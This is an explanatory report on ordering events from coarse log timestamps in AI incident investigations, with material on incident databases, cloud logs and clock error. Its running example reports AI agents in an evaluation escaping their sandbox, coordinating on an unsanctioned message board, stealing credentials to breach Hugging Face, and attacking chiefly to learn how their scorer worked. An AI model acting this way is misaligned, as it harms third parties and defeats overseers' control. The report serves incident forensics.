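# Inferring cause from coarsely timestamped logs in AI incidents and agent failures

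## Why finding a cause depends on knowing the order of events

An AI incident is an event, or a series of events, in which an AI system caused harm or nearly did. Investigators work mainly from computer logs recorded during the incident, and most log entries have a timestamp. Often the timestamp is coarse, giving the minute but not the second, or only the day. Two events can then have the same timestamp even if one happened before the other. A cause has to come before its effect, so an investigator who suspects that one of these events caused the other can't tell from the timestamps alone whether they happened in the right order. Engineers of distributed computer systems, medical statisticians and accident investigators faced versions of this problem long before AI agents existed, and many of the methods that help with it come from their work.

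### Two events at 17:06

In July 2026 AI agents (language models that use software tools to work through a task in steps) broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents ran on two OpenAI models. OpenAI was measuring the models' hacking ability, with some safeguards off, in an environment meant to have no open route to the internet. According to the account OpenAI published that August, agents exploited a flaw in an internal service that supplied software packages, reached the internet, found login credentials already exposed there, and used them to get into parts of Hugging Face's infrastructure between 11 and 13 July. OpenAI let outside researchers from METR and Redwood Research examine the agents' behaviour. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026)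 counted roughly 1,200 agents that talked to one another on an unsanctioned message board, about 700 of which joined the attack. Many had tasks that were impossible to complete honestly, and the researchers concluded that the attack was mostly an attempt to learn how the automatic scorer worked. Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself, and its staff used AI tools to rebuild a timeline from more than 17,000 recorded events, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). When the company published that disclosure on 16 July, it did not yet know which model was behind the attack. OpenAI connected the attack to its own agents on 20 July.

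OpenAI's report ends with a table of about seventy key events, with times to the minute in UTC. Only two rows share a minute, 17:06 on 12 July. In one, agents used a harvested token (a string of characters that a computer system accepts as proof of permission) to open an internal Hugging Face storage area. In the other, agents ran code on Hugging Face production servers and took credentials.

The timestamps don't show whether the agents stole the credentials before or after the storage access, so we can't infer from the timestamps alone that the agents used a stolen credential to open the storage. The table lists the storage access first, but OpenAI gives no rule for ordering rows within a minute, so the printed order is weak evidence.

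Earlier rows show that the agents already had many credentials by 17:06, so the storage access need not have depended on anything taken in that minute. On the evening of 11 July, agents had confirmed that a token for Hugging Face's internal messaging platform worked. At 16:18 on 12 July, OpenAI records a much larger harvest: database credentials, three types of messaging token, a key for a cloud service account and dozens of keys for outside services. Ten minutes later, agents checked another messaging token and found it valid. The storage access may still have depended on a credential taken at 17:06, because OpenAI calls the token that opened the storage a "harvested platform token" and does not trace it to a particular theft.

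A row in a table like this can also cover a stretch of activity. OpenAI's row for 20:15 on 26 June, for example, includes two accounts that agents created at 20:28 and 20:37. The credential theft at 17:06 on 12 July involved deploying code, patching it and running it again, so it probably took some time. It may have begun before the storage access and finished after it. In that case, the question of which came first can't be answered as worded, and it is more useful to ask whether the agents had a particular credential by the time they opened the storage.

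### Resolution, clock error and event intervals

These investigations often use logs and transcripts. A log records events as a system runs, such as who opened which file on a storage server. A transcript records the messages, reasoning, tool calls and tool results from one agent run. Wijk and her colleagues' main evidence included about 1,300 transcripts, and they caution that the times in their charts are reconstructed and may be slightly off.

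A timestamp is the time attached to a log entry. Its resolution, written Δ, is the smallest difference it can show, so OpenAI's table has a Δ of one minute. Clock error is the difference between a clock's reading and the true time, and ε is the largest error an investigator thinks possible. *Guidelines for Defining Packet Timestamps* (Mizrahi, Fabini and Morton, 2020) uses a slightly wider notion for internet protocols, timestamp error, which compares the timestamp with a reference clock at the moment of the event it marks. By that definition, a log entry's timestamp can be wrong even when the clock is right, if the software wrote the entry late.

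Clocks can have very fine resolutions "and yet be wildly inaccurate", as Paxson (1998) warns in *Framework for IP Performance Metrics*, but people often take fine resolution for accuracy. Suppose a storage server's clock reports milliseconds but runs a minute fast, while a second server's clock is correct. An agent opens the storage at 17:06:30.250, but the log shows 17:07:30.250. Another agent steals credentials from the second server at 17:07:00.000, and the log shows that time. An investigator who merges the two logs will place the theft about 30 seconds before the storage access, although it happened about 30 seconds after. The milliseconds don't prevent this error, and they make the wrong order look more certain than coarse timestamps would.

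If the fast clock had timestamped both events, their order would still be correct, because both times would be wrong by the same minute. Ordering events from two clocks depends on the difference between the clocks, which Paxson calls their relative offset. Even a single clock gives a reliable order only while nobody adjusts it. A computer that corrects its time by setting its clock back can give a later event an earlier timestamp.

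Resolution and clock error together determine the event interval, the range of times within which the event could have happened. If a system drops the seconds instead of rounding, an event stamped t happened somewhere in

t − ε ≤ true time < t + Δ + ε.

With perfect clocks, the two events stamped 17:06 both happened between 17:06:00 and 17:07:00. If each clock might be wrong by up to five seconds, that range widens to 17:05:55 to 17:07:05, and an event stamped 17:07 on another such clock could have happened before one stamped 17:06. The order of two events can therefore be uncertain even when their timestamps differ, if their possible time ranges overlap. Estimating how probable each order is requires further assumptions about when in its range each event happened.

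### What order can rule out

The requirement that a cause come before its effect dates back at least to Hume, who in 1748 defined a cause as "an object followed by another", where the second would never have existed without the first. Timestamps give direct evidence only about the first part of this definition, whether one event followed the other.

The order of events can therefore rule out a cause, but it can't confirm one by itself. If timestamps to the second showed that the storage access at 17:06 finished before any credentials left the servers, the theft could not have enabled the access. Investigators could conclude this without knowing anything about tokens or servers. If the timestamps showed that the theft came first, it would remain only a possible cause. In the same incident, agents also began attacking OpenAI's own infrastructure on 9 July, two days before the break-in at Hugging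 Face, but OpenAI concluded that this activity did not contribute to the break-in.

A theft and an access logged in the same minute could be causally related in three ways. The theft may have caused the access, if an agent took a token in the first seconds of the minute and used it in the last. The access may have led to the theft, if something in the storage area pointed agents to the servers they then stole from. OpenAI does not report this, but the timestamps do not rule it out. Or neither event influenced the other, and both resulted from something earlier. The obvious candidate is the large harvest at 16:18, which could have given one agent what it needed to access the storage and another what it needed to access the servers. An earlier version (2008) of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on causation treats telling these arrangements apart as the problem of causal direction.

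The best defence depends on which explanation is right. If credentials stolen at 17:06 gave access to the storage, blocking that theft would have prevented the access, at least for the moment. If credentials taken at 16:18 made both events possible, a defence that started at 17:05 might have stopped the server theft without protecting the storage, and it would have been better to cancel those earlier credentials.

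Two events with the same timestamp may also be unrelated, and such coincidences are more likely here than in most accidents. Wijk and colleagues count more than 70,000 messages and files on the main message board over roughly five days, or more than nine a minute. At that rate, almost any event shares its minute with several others, most of them unrelated to it. When hundreds of agents are active at once, a shared timestamp is poor evidence that two events are connected.

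### When the first to act is the cause

Besides ruling out candidates, the order of events sometimes shows which of two events caused a result when either would have been enough. *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) gives the philosophers' standard example. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle with perfect aim, and Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it. Lawyers commonly ask whether a result would have happened "but for" the event in question. By that test Suzy's throw was not a cause, since Billy's rock would have broken the bottle anyway, yet her throw plainly broke it. This is called preemption, where one potential cause produces the result before the other can. David Lewis built the best-known account of causation on but-for dependence in 1973, but doubts about preemption later led him to revise it fairly radically, according to the Stanford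 Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation*.

Halpern and Pearl (2008), in *Causes and Explanations*, handle the case by writing down what depends on what. Their simplest model has three variables, each true or false: Suzy throws (ST), Billy throws (BT) and the bottle shatters (BS). The bottle shatters if either of them throws. Suzy and Billy have identical roles in this model, so their definition counts both throws as causes, and the model has no way to express the difference between Suzy's rock landing first and both landing together. Halpern and Pearl therefore add two variables, SH for Suzy's rock hitting the bottle and BH for Billy's rock hitting it while it is still intact:

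SH = ST  
BH = BT and not SH  
BS = SH or BH

The test is easiest to follow in the simpler form that Halpern proposed in 2015. An analyst asks what would have happened without the suspected cause, and may hold any of the other variables at their actual values. Billy's rock never hit an intact bottle, so the analyst can hold BH at false while removing Suzy's throw. SH then becomes false and the bottle survives, so her throw was a cause. If the analyst removes Billy's throw instead, Suzy's rock still breaks the bottle, whichever other variables are held at their actual values, so his throw was not a cause.

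A sceptic can object that the second equation has Suzy winning the race built into it. Halpern and Pearl anticipate this, and they offer a version in which nobody's name appears in the general rules. Time runs in steps. The bottle is hit at step i if someone throws at step i and it was not already broken at step i − 1, and once broken it stays broken:

Hᵢ = Tᵢ and not BSᵢ₋₁  
BSᵢ = BSᵢ₋₁ or Hᵢ

If Suzy's throw is entered at step 1 and Billy's at step 2, hers comes out as the cause, and swapping the steps makes his the cause. The reply works, but it needs the order of the throws as an input, which tied timestamps don't provide. Entering both throws at the same step can also lead to a mistake. Halpern and Pearl think it reasonable to call both throws causes if the rocks really strike together. But rocks that strike within the same minute may not strike together, so an analyst who treats a shared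 timestamp as true simultaneity will blame both throwers even if only one broke the bottle.

Such backup causes are likely to be common where many agents pursue the same goal. On 9 July one of OpenAI's agents gained full control of the virtual machine that hosted its test environment. Later that night a second agent independently did the same, then reached the internet. Some agents on the message board had the same task as others. If any one of them had been absent, another would quite possibly have done its part, so applying the but-for test to each agent separately could lead us to conclude that no agent caused anything.

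The storage access could also be a case of preemption. Suppose a token stolen at either 16:18 or 17:06 would have opened the storage. Neither theft then passes the but-for test, and the cause is whichever theft supplied the token the agent actually used. Halpern and Pearl conclude from such cases that to argue for one cause over another, an investigator needs a fact that would have been different if the other had been the cause. That fact may concern timing, but it could also be the side from which a bullet entered in a shooting or, here, which token the agent used. A storage log that recorded which token the agent presented, matched against lists of what each theft yielded, might settle the question without more precise timestamps.

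The verdict still depends on the analyst. Halpern and Pearl accept that two closely related models of the same events can give different causes, and they regard that as a strength because it moves the argument to which model describes the events better. Halpern adds that he knows of no convincing way to show that any definition of cause is the right one. Investigators should therefore report the order of events they assumed along with any finding about cause, so that others can see what would change if the order were different.

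### One failure or many

Finding what caused a particular failure requires different evidence from finding what tends to cause failures like it. The first is a question of single-case causation, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Metaphysics of Causation* calls token causation, also known as singular or actual causation. Halpern contrasts the general claim that smoking causes lung cancer with the claim that one man's thirty years of smoking caused his cancer last year. In the Hugging Face incident, a single-case question is whether the theft at 17:06 supplied the token that opened the storage. A general question is whether agents that can message one another break out of test environments more often than agents that cannot.

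A common cause of intrusions may not be the cause of a particular one. Stolen credentials might be a leading cause of intrusions, for example, even if the credentials stolen at 17:06 played no part in the storage access. Evidence from a thousand similar incidents might make one order of the theft and the access more plausible, but it would not establish which happened first.

Coarse timestamps affect investigations of single incidents and studies of many incidents differently. In a single incident, one tie can prevent investigators from finding the cause if it is between the two events that matter. A study of many incidents can tolerate a good number of ties if the errors they introduce fall evenly in both directions, but they may well not. If a database dates software changes by the day they went live and failures by the day someone reported them, failures will tend to look later than they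 were, and some that began before a change will appear to follow it. Collecting more incidents dated the same way will make the wrong answer look more certain.

The two questions still depend on each other. Halpern and Pearl's equations for a single event encode general knowledge, such as that a rock breaks a bottle or that a valid token opens a storage area. An investigator combines that knowledge with evidence from the log about what happened this time, including what happened first if the answer depends on it.

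## How precisely AI incident records give the time

After an AI incident, investigators may work with logs whose timestamp format allows nanoseconds and with database entries that give only a year. Most public databases give one date per incident, and that date can mean different things in different entries.

### What a database's single date stands for

The AI Incident Database is a public archive of news stories, court filings and other documents about harm or near harm involving AI. Its editors group documents about the same event into one incident and give it a single date. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) tells editors to use the day the harmful event happened, such as the day a vehicle hit something or a law firm filed a defective motion. If the harm continued for some time, editors use the date of the earliest documented harm.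 For a connected series of events, such as a fraud campaign, they use the date of the earliest event they can identify.

If the sources give none of these dates, editors use the date of a lawsuit, complaint, recall or investigation. Failing that, they use the date of the first public report of harm or, as a last resort, the publication date of their main source. These substitutes normally fall after the harm, so they make incidents look later than they were. We can infer from a lawsuit's date that the alleged harm had begun by then, but not how long before. The entry still shows a date precise to the day, even though it may be several years off.

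Editors who fall back on a lawsuit's date are supposed to explain why in a free-text note, but anyone who downloads the database and counts incidents by month or year can easily miss it. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen et al., 2026) compared calendar years to see whether chatbots were increasingly encouraging, or failing to discourage, self-harm. It found two fully matching incidents in the database for 2024 and 12 for 2025. A death in late 2024 would be counted under 2025 if editors could date it only by a lawsuit from that year.

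Some incidents have no single correct date. Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, call this problem "temporal ambiguities". Their main example is the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities wrongly accused families of tax fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. A natural start for the incident would be when the problematic parts of the algorithm entered the decision process, but it is unclear when that happened. The end is just as hard to date, because many children went into foster care and the accusations left families with severe financial burdens. Disinformation campaigns are also hard to date because they keep changing and have no obvious last day.

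More precise records would only partly help here, because the editors first have to decide which event they are dating. An accusation against one family probably has a date, even if the scandal as a whole doesn't. The editors describe a tension between treating all the harm as one incident and treating each family's harm as a separate one. For campaigns, Atherton and McGregor's 2026 guide lets editors keep one record for the whole campaign and separate records for events within it that have a useful date, victim or consequence of their own.

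The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor uses software to group news articles about the same event and language models to identify which groups describe an AI incident. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, the process runs daily on events from one to four days earlier, and later articles are likely to end up in a separate entry. A harm and a court ruling on it a month later could therefore appear as two incidents. The methodology doesn't define the date shown on an entry, so it is safest to treat that date as the time of the news coverage unless the articles report when the incident happened.

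A third collection, the AIAAIC Repository, has separate "Released" and "Occurred" fields, as Agarwal and Nene (2025) note in *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure*. They propose a common format for all such databases, in which editors would enter the exact date of an incident and, if applicable, the time. That would make the times more precise, but the format has only one field for when the incident occurred, so an editor would have to choose between the start of the failure, the first harm and the moment somebody noticed.

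### Dates with their precision marked

MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, publishes a catalogue of attacks on AI systems called *ATLAS* (2026). Each case study has one field for the date and another for the date's granularity, which can be day, month or year. At least four case studies have the date 1 January 2020 with the granularity "Year", including a test attack on a Microsoft cloud service and a flood of altered ransomware samples sent to VirusTotal, a malware-sharing site. A fifth, about fooling a face identification service, has the same date with the granularity "Day". The date field alone would suggest that all five happened on 1 January 2020.

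The granularity field can't show which part of an incident the date refers to. ATLAS dates one attack on a Chinese tax office's facial recognition system to 2020, at year granularity, but according to the description, the scheme began in 2018. ATLAS dates another incident to 13 July 2025, when somebody added malicious code to Amazon's Q coding extension. The code didn't reach users until a release on 17 July, and Amazon acknowledged the problem on 23 July. An analyst who takes 13 July as the start of users' exposure will be four days early, even though the date is correct to the day.

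Within a case study, ATLAS links the steps of an attack with a field called "leads-to" but gives no times for them. These links record what the analysts concluded about the order, so they are useful as a hypothesis but aren't independent evidence. MITRE's *incident xsd*, an older format for security incidents, has several time fields, including separate ones for when an organisation officially opened the incident and when it first contained it. With fields like these, an investigator can at least tell which event each time belongs to.

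### What mandatory reports ask for

Few AI developers have to report incidents. California's SB 53 and, from 2027, New York's RAISE Act apply to a handful of frontier developers and cover only catastrophic-scale harms, security breaches and loss of control, according to Mengesha and colleagues. Neither law requires the reports to be public. The EU's AI Act applies to a wider group, including providers and deployers of systems it classes as high-risk.

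California's SB 53 requires an incident report to include the date, but not the time of day. The RAISE Act, in the version New York's legislature passed in 2025, also requires the date. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models is more useful to an investigator because it calls for the start and end dates of a serious incident, or the best approximations if the exact dates are unclear.

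The date when a company learned of an incident also matters, because reporting deadlines usually run from it. SB 53 gives developers 15 days from discovery. This date is easy to confuse with the date of the incident itself, and the two can be far apart. OpenAI connected the attack on Hugging Face to its own agents nine days after the attack began. So much of that attack happened within three days that even correct dates would leave most of its events unordered. To order them, investigators need the underlying logs, which are subject to separate legal requirements.

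### Cloud logs, model responses and metrics

AWS, Amazon's cloud computing business, offers a log called CloudTrail that records requests to a customer's cloud services, with times given to the second. According to AWS's *CloudTrail record contents for management, data, and network activity events*, each time is when the request was completed, by the clock of the machine that handled it. AWS generally synchronises these clocks over the network but states no limit on the remaining error.

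Timestamping requests when they finish can reverse their order. Suppose an agent starts a slow request at 17:06:02 and a quick one at 17:06:05. If the quick one finishes at 17:06:06 and the slow one at 17:06:09, sorting by timestamp will put the quick one first. CloudTrail also produces records of unusual activity, called Insights events, with a time field of the same name. AWS's *CloudTrail record contents for Insights events for trails* defines that field as the time when the unusual activity started or stopped, so the field has two meanings in a log that merges both kinds of record.

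An investigator can't use the position of CloudTrail records to tell which of two events with the same timestamp came first, because events appear in no specific order within the log files, according to AWS's *Understanding CloudTrail events*. A file can contain records written at any point before delivery, AWS notes, so its delivery time gives only the latest possible time for its contents. A single action can also produce two records if it involves two customers' accounts. These records share an identifier, which an analyst should check before treating them as separate events that happened at the same time.

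Records from model providers have similar limits. OpenAI's API, the interface through which other software uses its models, gives each response a creation time in whole seconds. If the response arrives in pieces, every piece has the same creation time. One response can contain several tool calls, so those calls share a timestamp, which isn't the time any of them ran. The software that runs the agent carries out the calls afterwards, one by one or in parallel. Only that software's log can show when each call started and finished.

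Monitoring metrics, such as error rates or network traffic, usually summarise a period or sample it at intervals. Prometheus, a widely used open-source monitoring system, collects measurements once a minute by default. If traffic jumps between two measurements, the investigator knows only that the increase began during that minute. Metrics can also lose resolution with age. Amazon's monitoring service, CloudWatch, keeps one-minute data for 15 days, five-minute data for 63 days and hourly data for 15 months. An investigator who requests the metrics three months after an incident will get only hourly data, in which events that happened minutes apart may fall within the same hour.

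Agent transcripts vary the most in how precisely they give the time, because they have no common format. Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's software for testing models, gives each event in a run its own timestamp, while some transcripts from the evaluation group METR give no times for individual actions. A transcript without times still shows the order of the messages within one run, but it is hard to compare with another agent's transcript or match to a server log.

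| Record | Resolution | What the time refers to |
|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | One day | The harm if editors can date it, otherwise a lawsuit, first report or publication |
| OECD monitor | Not defined in the methodology | Probably news coverage |
| AIAAIC Repository | Not in Agarwal and Nene's list of fields | Separate "Released" and "Occurred" fields |
| MITRE ATLAS | Day, month or year, as marked | Varies between case studies |
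| Reports under SB 53 and RAISE (2025 text) | One day | The incident |
| Reports under the EU code of practice | One day, or an approximation | The start and end of the incident |
| AWS CloudTrail | One second | Completion of a request |
| OpenAI API responses | One second | Creation of the whole response |
| CloudWatch metrics | Often one minute, coarser with age | A summary of the period |
| Agent transcripts | From fractions of a second to no times at all | Depends on the software |

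### Four sources of error

The resolution in the table shows only how far rounding can move a recorded time from the true one. Clock error, late recording and missing times each affect the event interval differently.

Rounding widens the interval by the resolution, Δ. Sometimes it happens after the original system has recorded a finer time. OCR-APT, a research system that uses a language model to reconstruct cyberattacks, reduces timestamps to whole seconds, so two events a tenth of a second apart can end up with the same timestamp even if the original log had them in order. An investigator can often avoid this kind of error by going back to the original log.

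Clock error widens the interval by up to ε on each side, and it can be large. In a 2007 study of about 8,000 web servers, only about 74% had clocks within ten seconds of a reference clock, according to *SoK*, a review of how intrusion-detection research handles time (Heinzl and Nissl, 2026). Well-run cloud servers today probably keep much better time, but the study is a good reason not to assume that an unfamiliar machine's clock is right to the second.

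In late recording, the timestamp gives the time when software received or wrote a record, which is later than the event itself. OpenTelemetry, an open standard for collecting logs and other data from software, has separate fields for the two times. "Timestamp" is when the event occurred, by the clock at its source, and "ObservedTimestamp" is when the collecting software received it. Both fields can store times to the nanosecond. If a server loses its connection to the collecting software at 17:02 and regains it at 17:09, seven minutes of events may get an observed time of 17:09, in whatever order they arrive.

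Late recording moves only the early end of the interval, because a system can't observe an event before it happens. If the longest possible delay is L, and the system drops any digits finer than its resolution, an event with an observed timestamp t happened somewhere in

t − L − ε ≤ true time < t + Δ + ε.

With a delay of up to seven minutes, a clock error of up to one second and a resolution of one second, an event the collector observed at 17:09:00 happened between 17:01:59 and 17:09:02. The delay accounts for nearly all of that range, so a more accurate clock would barely narrow it. CloudTrail can mark a record as delayed, so investigators know that its delivery time is a poor estimate of when the request happened.

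When a record has no time, there is no t from which to calculate an interval, so the investigator has to find limits elsewhere, for example from the messages before and after an action in a transcript. Software often substitutes another time instead. OpenTelemetry's source timestamp is optional, and the standard recommends using the observed time if it is absent. A single column can then contain times with two different meanings, much like the date column in the AI Incident Database. Heinzl and Nissl describe an older system for combining security alerts that made similar substitutions. It used the time of detection if possible, then the time of the report, then the time of receipt, and its designers acknowledged that this could introduce errors.

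Whole records can also be missing, for example when an outage stops a service from sending its events to CloudTrail. Heinzl and Nissl warn against treating the lack of a record as proof that nothing happened. If the server log for 17:05 is missing, the first theft in the surviving log may not be the first that occurred. Attackers can also change file timestamps, and allowing for rounding or clock error won't correct for that.

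### The order that sorting creates

Investigators usually merge their logs and sort the entries by timestamp, because a single timeline is much easier to read than a dozen files. Each log contains only what one system recorded, so the order of entries from different systems comes from the sorting software. No system recorded that order, even though the merged timeline looks as if one did.

When log entries have the same timestamp, their order in the timeline often has nothing to do with the incident. Many sorting programs leave tied entries in the order they received them. If an analyst using such a program loads the server log before the storage log, every server event will come before every storage event with the same timestamp. With 50 such ties, the timeline will show the server event first all 50 times. This could easily look like evidence that the server events caused the storage events,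 even though it only reflects the loading order. Loading the logs in the opposite order would reverse the pattern, which is an easy way to find out which conclusions depend on the sorting.

Combining logs with different resolutions can also put events in the wrong order, even without an exact tie. Suppose an agent steals a credential at 17:06:05 and opens a storage area with it at 17:06:50. The server log records the theft to the second, but the storage log gives only 17:06. Many programs treat a time without seconds as the start of the minute, so the timeline puts the storage access at 17:06:00, five seconds before the theft instead of 45 seconds after it. An investigator could then wrongly rule out the theft as the cause of the access. Every other entry in the storage log will also move to the start of its minute.

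Late recording can rearrange a timeline more severely. If one log gives event times and another gives observed times, merging them will tend to place the second log's events too late. A supposed effect may then appear to follow its supposed cause when it actually came first. It helps to keep each entry's source, its position in the original file and all of its time fields after the merge, so that an analyst can later treat two entries as unordered if their event intervals overlap.

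### How often researchers state their clock error

Calculating an event interval requires a value for ε, the limit on the clock error left after synchronisation, but research on intrusion detection rarely gives one. Heinzl and Nissl reviewed systems that look for attacks in the logs of individual computers, and related work on combining alerts and investigating attacks. They selected 175 papers and checked the full text of 160. None of the systems came with a numerical value for this limit, although any system that orders events on two machines by their timestamps depends on one.

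The review's example resembles the question about Hugging Face's credentials. An attacker reads a credential on one computer, and somebody logs in to a second computer. To conclude that the login used the stolen credential, an investigator has to assume, among other things, that the theft came first. The timestamps support that assumption only if the theft's timestamp is earlier by more than the two clocks could differ.

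Some of the papers discuss clocks but give no numbers. Of 29 papers on combining alerts, six required synchronised clocks, allowed for drift or assumed a maximum gap between clocks. AIQL, a language for searching security logs, comes with a system that synchronises its clocks over the network and checks them against a server, but the paper gives no figure for the remaining error. Few papers state the precision of their timestamps either. SLEUTH, which reconstructs attacks from a computer's activity records, has a resolution of one millisecond, and OCR-APT uses whole seconds. As with the fast storage clock in the earlier example, SLEUTH's millisecond resolution does not show whether two computers' clocks agree.

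The way Heinzl and Nissl chose the papers makes this result more striking. They took highly cited papers from several periods, added well-known systems, and included every detection, investigation or reasoning system their search had found that dealt with clocks, timestamps, incomplete data or tampering. Papers chosen this way should discuss clock error more than the field as a whole does. But they found the relevant passages by keyword search, so they may have missed statements in unusual wording. They also left out research on analysing cloud logs, which may be better or worse in this respect.

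Methods for dealing with timestamp error already exist. Researchers in digital forensics estimate a clock's error by comparing its timestamps with a reference source, and formal techniques can check patterns of events when every timestamp has a bounded error. Heinzl and Nissl suggest that developers may overlook the issue because they test their systems on recorded datasets, but Heinzl and Nissl can't tell from their data whether that is the reason. One system in the sample, by King and colleagues, linked events on different computers without needing synchronised clocks. It followed recorded network packets from one machine to the next, and a packet must leave the first machine before it arrives at the second.

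## Working out which orders of events are possible

Once an investigator has an event interval for each log entry, they can compare the intervals to find which pairs of events could have happened in only one order. For the other pairs, the investigator can estimate how probable each order is, or look for evidence that doesn't depend on clocks, such as a message that one agent sent and another received.

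### What the timestamps settle

Event A certainly came before event B if A's interval ends before B's begins. An event stamped t has an interval from t − ε to t + Δ + ε, so with each log's own resolution Δ and clock error ε, that condition is

t(B) − t(A) ≥ Δ(A) + ε(A) + ε(B).

Whether A must have come before B depends on the resolution of A's timestamp but not B's, because dropping digits can make an event look earlier than it was but never later. Suppose two servers have perfect clocks, and one records A to the second as 17:05:58 while the other records B to the minute as 17:06. A must have come first, because B happened at 17:06:00 or later. If A is instead recorded as 17:06 and B as 17:06:50, either could have come first.

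If two logs record only minutes and each clock may be five seconds off, the timestamps have to differ by at least 70 seconds to show which event came first. Since the timestamps are in whole minutes, that means at least two minutes. If the same clock stamped both events and nobody adjusted it in between, any difference between the timestamps shows the order.

Better synchronisation makes ε smaller but can't remove it, because computers synchronise their clocks by exchanging messages and can't tell exactly how long each message took to arrive. *Probabilistic Fair Ordering of Events* (Haseeb, Geng and colleagues, 2026) cites a proof that no method can guarantee that n clocks agree more closely than U(1 − 1/n), where U is the difference between the longest and shortest message delay. For two clocks and delays that vary by 40 microseconds, the limit is 20 microseconds. That matters to a stock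 exchange, but in a log stamped to the second, the timestamps' resolution is a much bigger problem.

Two events can have a definite order even if both their intervals overlap a third event's. Suppose A happened between 0 and 60 seconds, B between 30 and 90, and C between 70 and 130. B's interval overlaps both of the others, but A certainly came before C. An analyst who treats overlapping events as simultaneous might group all three and lose the order of A and C. A partial order, in which some pairs are ordered and others are not, is better because it keeps this information. Here it leaves three possible sequences: A-B-C, A-C-B and B-A-C.

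### How often a cause ties with its effect

Suppose a cause happens u seconds into a recording period of length Δ, and its effect follows after a lag of ℓ seconds, where ℓ is shorter than Δ. They get the same timestamp if u + ℓ is less than Δ, so the cause has to fall in the first Δ − ℓ seconds of the period. If it is equally likely to fall anywhere in the period, the chance of a tie is

(Δ − ℓ) / Δ = 1 − ℓ/Δ.

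If a log records times only to the minute, an effect five seconds after its cause gets the same timestamp 11 times in 12. An effect 30 seconds after its cause gets the same timestamp half the time. If a database records only dates, an effect six hours after its cause gets the same date three times in four.

The formula assumes that the clocks agree and that the cause is equally likely to occur at any moment within the period. A scheduled job that starts exactly on the minute and causes a failure five seconds later will have the same timestamp as that failure every time.

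Agents often act within seconds of receiving a tool's result, so we should expect tied timestamps when one action quickly leads to another. An analyst who considers only events with an earlier timestamp than the failure will throw out most of the fast-acting causes. Willassen (2008) proves in *Hypothesis-Based Investigation of Digital Timestamps* that if a clock never runs backwards, a cause's timestamp is earlier than or equal to its effect's. Events that tie with the failure therefore have to be kept as possible causes.

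### The chance that one event came first

One order of events can be more likely even when their intervals overlap. Suppose two servers have accurate clocks, but one drops the seconds and records event A at 17:06, while the other rounds to the nearest minute and records event B at 17:07. A happened between 0 and 60 seconds after 17:06:00, and B happened between 30 and 90 seconds after it.

Assume that each event is equally likely to fall anywhere in its interval, and that the time of one tells us nothing about the time of the other. B can have come first only if both events fell between 30 and 60 seconds. The chance of that is 1/2 × 1/2, or 1/4, and in that case either order is equally likely. So B came first with probability 1/8 and A with probability 7/8. For any two intervals of equal length w, where B's starts d seconds after A's and they overlap, the chance that A came first is

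1 − ½(1 − d/w)².

Clock errors often cluster around a typical value instead of spreading evenly. *Beyond Lamport, Towards Probabilistic Fair Ordering* (2025) describes a system in which each computer learns the distribution of its own clock error from repeated synchronisation checks. If the two errors are independent and each follows a normal distribution centred on zero, their difference is also normal, and the chance that A came first is

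Φ( (t(B) − t(A)) / √(σ(A)² + σ(B)²) ),

where σ is the standard deviation of each clock's error and Φ gives the probability that a standard normal variable falls below a value. If the timestamps are two seconds apart and each clock has a standard deviation of one second, A came first with a probability of about 92%.

Both calculations assume that the events' times are independent, which is false if one event caused the other. If A caused B five seconds later, for example, B's time depends on A's. Whichever event was the cause certainly came first. The figure of 7/8 applies to two unrelated events, so it can't be used as the probability that A came first in an argument that A caused B.

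An investigator can instead ask how likely each causal story was to produce the timestamps. If A happened five seconds before B, the timestamps 17:06 and 17:07 would appear whenever A fell between 25 and 60 seconds past 17:06, a window of 35 seconds. If B happened five seconds before A, they would appear only when B fell between 30 and 55 seconds past 17:06, a window of 25 seconds. An investigator who started with no preference between the two stories should now give a probability of 35/60, or about 58%, to the story in which A came first, which is much lower than 7/8. If a single clock gives both events the same timestamp, the two windows are equally long, so the timestamps are no evidence about the direction.

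The most likely orders for different pairs of events can also contradict one another. Suppose A happened at second 3. B is a request that an agent made twice, at seconds 1 and 4, and the log doesn't show which attempt succeeded. The investigator gives the earlier attempt 40% and the later one 60%. C is also a request made twice, at seconds 2 and 5, and the investigator gives the earlier attempt 60% and the later one 40%. The most likely orders are then A before B (60%), B before C (64%) and C before A (60%), which can't all be true.

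Haseeb and colleagues show that overlapping clock errors can produce such cycles too. Their program, Tommy, borrows methods from voting theory, where majorities can form similar cycles, and leaves events tied when their order is too uncertain. They found that it generally came closer to the true order than a simpler program that tied all events with overlapping intervals, but it made more mistakes in one scenario. An occasional mistake may be acceptable for an exchange that has to process every buy or sell order. But an investigator can usually leave a tie unresolved, and putting events in the wrong order could lead them to blame the wrong one.

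Calculating probabilities for whole sequences helps. In the example with the repeated requests, C-A-B has a probability of 36%, A-B-C and B-C-A have 24% each, and B-A-C has 16%. C-A-B is the most likely sequence, but B comes before C in the other three, which total 64%. An investigator who takes the order of every pair from the most likely sequence can therefore get a pair wrong. If a finding depends only on the order of B and C, it is better to report the 64% probability that B came first.

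### Counting the orders that remain

Four events with the same timestamp could have happened in 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 orders. If the investigator learns that one of them had to come before another, 12 orders remain, because swapping those two turns every allowed order into a forbidden one. Learning which of the other two events came first leaves six. If the investigator instead learns the order of three of the events, four orders remain, one for each place where the fourth event could go.

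When a log has several separate sets of tied timestamps, the number of possible orders for the whole log is the product of the numbers for each set. *Partial Order Resolution of Event Logs for Process Conformance Checking* (van der Aa, Leopold and Weidlich, 2020) gives the example of a hospital log in which staff checked a patient's insurance and wrote a treatment plan at 14:00, then contacted the patient's doctor and transferred the patient to a ward at 15:00. Each pair could have happened in either order, so there are four possible orders overall, and only one follows the hospital's procedure. An auditor who treats all four as equally likely will call the case 25% compliant, while one who accepts any case with at least one compliant order will find nothing wrong.

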